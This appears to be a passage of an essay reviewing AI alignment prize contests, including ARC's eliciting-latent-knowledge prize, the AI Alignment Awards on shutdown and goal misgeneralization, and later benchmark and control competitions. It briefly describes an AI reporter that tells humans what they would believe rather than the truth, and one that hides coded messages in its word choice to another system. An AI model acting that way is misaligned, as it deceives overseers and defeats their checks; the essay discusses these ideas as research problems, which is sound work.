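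The commenter Raemon replied that most people with the capacity to mentor were already doing it. Another commenter added that senior researchers' time was the scarcest resource in the field, and that money was unlikely to create more of it. If a prize persuaded them to mentor more, they would have less time for research and for evaluating grants. This commenter preferred having senior researchers mentor teams instead of individuals, and relying more on peers, good introductory materials, and people from other fields who could teach general research skills.

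The thread contains a partial counterexample. A researcher, almost certainly Kosoy, offered to mentor new people for about four hours a week, especially if they wanted to work on the learning-theoretic agenda, but didn't know how to reach them. Two readers told her to write a post. At least some mentoring time was going unused because nobody had connected her with new people, and a prize wouldn't have fixed that either. Another commenter thought that AI safety camps, where people work on the subject together, had been significantly more effective than the prize.

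### The eliciting latent knowledge prize

In early 2022 Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran a much larger contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

ARC illustrated the problem with a system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the camera will show. A thief might take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The system's predictions could depend on the fact that the diamond was gone, while a person watching the video would think the diamond was safe. ARC wanted to train a "reporter", an added component that answers questions about what has happened. But people can only grade its answers in situations they understand. In those situations, an honest reporter gives the same answers as one that has learned to predict what a human would believe, and the two differ only where people can't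 check the answers.

Entrants for the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* had to propose a training method that survived every counterexample ARC had described so far, but they did not have to solve the whole problem. ARC would pay $5,000 for any proposal that met this requirement, and $50,000 for one it hadn't considered that was either promising enough or took a new idea to break. It also awarded between $1,000 and $5,000 each to four people for proposals they had already made.

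This was close to the threshold the commenter had suggested in 2019. Any number of people could win, so a beginner didn't have to beat a professional. Entrants could also email an outline and, if ARC had time, learn whether it was likely to qualify. This made the work less risky than writing for an open-ended essay contest.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *ELK prize results* reported 197 proposals. ARC awarded no $50,000 prizes, but it gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

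The most common winning idea shows how the threshold worked. Many people proposed rewarding the reporter when its answers helped a second AI system with some task, on the theory that true answers are more useful than false ones. ARC pointed out that a reporter could instead use its choice of words as a code to pass information to the second system. ARC thought this trick was essentially always available, so proposals defeated by it got at most an honorable mention. Some entrants blocked the trick by restricting the wording and requiring consistent answers. To defeat those proposals, ARC had to assume that the reporter hid its code in facts nobody could check, such as what was happening on the dark side of the moon. ARC considered this a substantial extra assumption, so it awarded those proposals prizes.

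Even with such a definite question, ARC said it had made many "fuzzy judgment calls" and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. It expected that it had made plenty of mistakes but didn't have time to correct them. It didn't say how many hours it spent judging, but the load must have been heavy, because the organization consisted of Christiano and one colleague, Mark Xu, according to *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (2022) by Holden Karnofsky, who was on ARC's board.

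Karnofsky also explained why ARC might have thought it worthwhile. The contest existed mostly to find people to hire, and ARC worried that good candidates were ruling themselves out because they overestimated how much experience they needed. Reading a weak proposal wastes less time if the reader is also looking for someone to hire. Mowshowitz and Slepnev had no jobs to fill, so they got much less from the same kind of work.

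ARC wanted to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing, and invited them to ask "dumb" questions. Its results don't include the number of new entrants. The winners included Demski and Maxwell, who had both won money from the AI Alignment Prize, and several other established researchers. But one recipient of an early award commented under *Prizes for ELK proposals* on LessWrong that they had been on the site for about a month and hadn't expected to win. They said the incentive was working, because the award made them want to try harder.

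The same comments contain some evidence for precommitment. ARC had at first said that it might close the contest early if it received more entries than it expected. This made one reader much more hesitant to work on a proposal, because they could only do so a little at a time over several weeks and might finish too late. Uncertainty about whether there will be another round could easily discourage a six-month project, given that uncertainty about a few weeks made this reader hesitate.

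### Did more money bring bad entries?

Slepnev had predicted that ten times the money would mostly attract bad entries. ARC paid almost fourteen times as much as the fourth round of the AI Alignment Prize, and the number and quality of the submissions surprised it. Several contained ideas or counterexamples that were new to ARC.

That is evidence against Slepnev, but it doesn't refute him. Most proposals won nothing, and most explored approaches that ARC had already considered. But ARC warned that failing to win didn't consistently indicate a proposal's value, since many interesting ideas didn't meet its condition. An unoriginal idea can also be good, and a funder looking for talent should be pleased when a newcomer independently arrives at something that full-time researchers have also thought of.

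Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reported 30 proposals from 25 people by the middle of January, with $70,000 going to eight of them. If each of the eight received one prize, the 167 later proposals won 24, and the share that won fell from about 27% to 14%. Slepnev would expect such a fall if word of the money had spread to weaker entrants. But the share could also have fallen without any change in who was entering, because later proposals had to deal with any new counterexamples ARC had published in the meantime, and some people sent in several proposals.

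ARC's judges could also reject a proposal as soon as they saw that a known counterexample defeated it. Mowshowitz and Slepnev had no similarly quick way to reject bad entries, so a large number of essays would have taken the earlier judges longer to assess. Slepnev's view may have been right for his own contest but not for large prizes in general.

### The AI Alignment Awards

Another two contests, announced in November 2022, also offered large prizes, but their questions were vaguer. One was about goal misgeneralization, in which an AI system remains capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. The other was about the shutdown problem, which is how to design a system that people can turn off even when shutdown would interfere with its goals. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, recommended a $75,000 grant for the shutdown contest.

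AI Alignment Awards advertised prizes of up to $100,000 but said most would be between $1,000 and $20,000. Entrants needed to write only 500 words. The announcement called people who had never done alignment research "our main target audience" and said one of the main purposes was to find those who might be good at it. If there were many entries, junior researchers would screen them before the senior judges read any.

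Sam Bowman, a machine learning researcher who was helping with another contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, expected this to look "pretty fishy" to established researchers. He thought the judging would probably be fair, but he was concerned about the combination of a lot of money, subjective criteria and a panel from a small, insular part of the field. He acknowledged that his own contest raised some of the same concerns, but it had more precise criteria, a larger and more diverse panel, and outside reviewers.

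Bowman was agreeing with a commenter called Jan, who had skimmed the four judges' publication records and found one first-author paper at a top machine learning conference between them. Jan wrote that it would seem to an outsider that the alignment community had hundreds of thousands of dollars but couldn't find a senior machine learning researcher who took its ideas seriously. A researcher who had worked on the shutdown problem added that the prize was an essay contest, and that calling it a research contest might offend actual researchers. The researcher also associated two of the judges with the view that alignment required a scientific revolution, and wondered what would happen to less radical proposals.

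The contest's organizers replied that they had chosen judges from the few people who had thought hard about these two problems. They said they had shown their plans to several machine learning researchers, none of whom called the panel extremely weird, and that they weren't mainly trying to attract established researchers. They agreed that precise criteria and a diverse panel were better, all else equal, but didn't think anyone had yet defined the problems well enough to grade answers precisely. Jan was unconvinced and guessed that over 60% of the people in his lab would react as he and Bowman had described.

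The organizers had a good answer to the complaint about criteria but a weaker one to the complaint about the panel. Nobody could have written an exact scoring scheme for goal misgeneralization in 2022, but the organizers could fairly easily have added one or two well-known machine learning researchers to the panel, and Jan had offered to suggest some.

In July 2023, AI Alignment Awards reported 118 submissions. Seven won final prizes of $5,000 to $16,000, totaling $61,000, and six people are listed as receiving honorable mentions of $1,000. The largest prize went to Elliott Thornley for theorems about why the shutdown problem is hard and a proposal for training agents that avoid it.

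The judges seem to have rewarded researchers' promise as much as their results. Thane Ruthenis received $11,000 for work on goal misgeneralization. John Wentworth, one of the judges, wrote that the proposal wasn't particularly promising, but he was impressed by how well Ruthenis understood one part of the problem. That makes sense in a contest meant to find promising researchers. Ruthenis had already won an ELK prize, and may have developed as a researcher from one contest to the next.

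Another $6,000 went to a team led by Ethan Perez for using language models to generate 154 sets of test questions for other models. A contest for 500-word proposals probably didn't prompt a project of that size. The award shows that at least one team of machine learning researchers was willing to enter, and that the panel would pay for experiments on existing models. But it is a weak answer to Bowman, because Perez was an advisor to the contest (for that reason, only his three teammates received the money) and because the researchers who were put off would not appear in the results.

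### Comparing the contests

| Contest | Entries | Main awards | Honorable mentions | Paid | Entries winning a main award | Paid per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, round 1 | over 40 | 6 | – | $15,000 | about 15% | about $375 |
| AI Alignment Prize, round 4 | 10 | 4 | – | $20,000 | 40% | $2,000 |
| ELK prize | 197 | 32 | 24 | $274,000 | 16% | about $1,390 |
| AI Alignment Awards | 118 | 7 | 6 | about $67,000 | 6% | about $570 |

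The larger contests clearly attracted more entries, but money alone can't be credited because they also differed from the AI Alignment Prize in many other ways. They set specific questions. ARC's contest had the backing of an organization and an enthusiastic advertisement from Karnofsky, and the AI Alignment Awards asked readers to forward a prepared message to student mailing lists. More people were interested in alignment by 2022 than in 2018. A 500-word entry also took much less work than most of the entries that won money from Mowshowitz and Slepnev.

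The percentages don't measure quality any better, because each panel set its own standard. ARC paid everyone who passed a fixed test, while the other judges picked the entries they liked best.

The two contests also don't test the novelty effect, because ARC and the AI Alignment Awards each reported on only one contest. Their results should therefore be compared with Slepnev's first round. We don't know whether a second ELK contest with the same money would have drawn 200 proposals or 50.

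### Prizes in 2025 and 2026

More recent contests have tended to ask for things that judges can test. In 2025, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, announced the winners of SafeBench, a competition for new benchmarks that measure or help reduce risks from AI. Judges can run a benchmark, though it may still measure the wrong thing. SafeBench had a $250,000 prize pool and awarded three first prizes of $50,000 and five smaller ones.

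In the related field of cooperation between AI systems, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest* had 197 participants, who made 878 attempts to submit an AI agent. Twenty-five teams reached the final evaluation. A doctoral student won, and an unaffiliated entrant came second. Outsiders may find it easier to compete when their agent's performance counts for more than their reputation or writing, though one contest is hardly enough to establish that.

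Delaney reaches a similar view of where prizes belong. He is most hopeful about hardware for verifying how people use AI chips, because a funder can specify in detail what a device should do. He also sees possibilities in AI control, which tries to keep systems safe even if they are misaligned. A contest could reward a weak model that reliably catches a stronger one's malicious actions within a fixed computing budget. For interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, he points to a $50,000 competition by the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Entrants had to find a model's hidden trigger, and anyone can check an answer by trying it.

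He considers a prize of perhaps billions of dollars for solving alignment itself, payable when a diverse panel of researchers agrees that it is solved. He doubts that one big prize is the best approach, since progress will probably come in many small steps. Regular awards for the best papers would reward those steps, but he worries that judging the papers would be a poor use of experts' time.

Delaney thinks advanced AI could later do much of the judging, which would be a reason to promise prizes now and evaluate the work then. This would help most where checking is already easy. But the same systems would also let people produce entries much faster. If the judges still had to decide whether an essay about alignment was right, they might have more to read than before.

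Entrants can gain by posting late, and Delaney also raises a broader version of this problem. Competitors have a reason to hide early results, useful tools and failed attempts from each other, so several teams may waste time on the same work. He suggests paying people for partial results and for promising attempts that failed, if they share them.

A reader of Delaney's article proposed a prize with the precommitment built in. Ten successive juries would judge each of ten years, the first meeting one year later and the last ten years later. Each jury would award $10 million to whoever had most helped things go well in the year it was judging. The scheme would take 20 years and cost $1 billion. Someone whose work looked unimportant at first would have nine more chances to win, if the fund survived and each new jury was willing to read the work.
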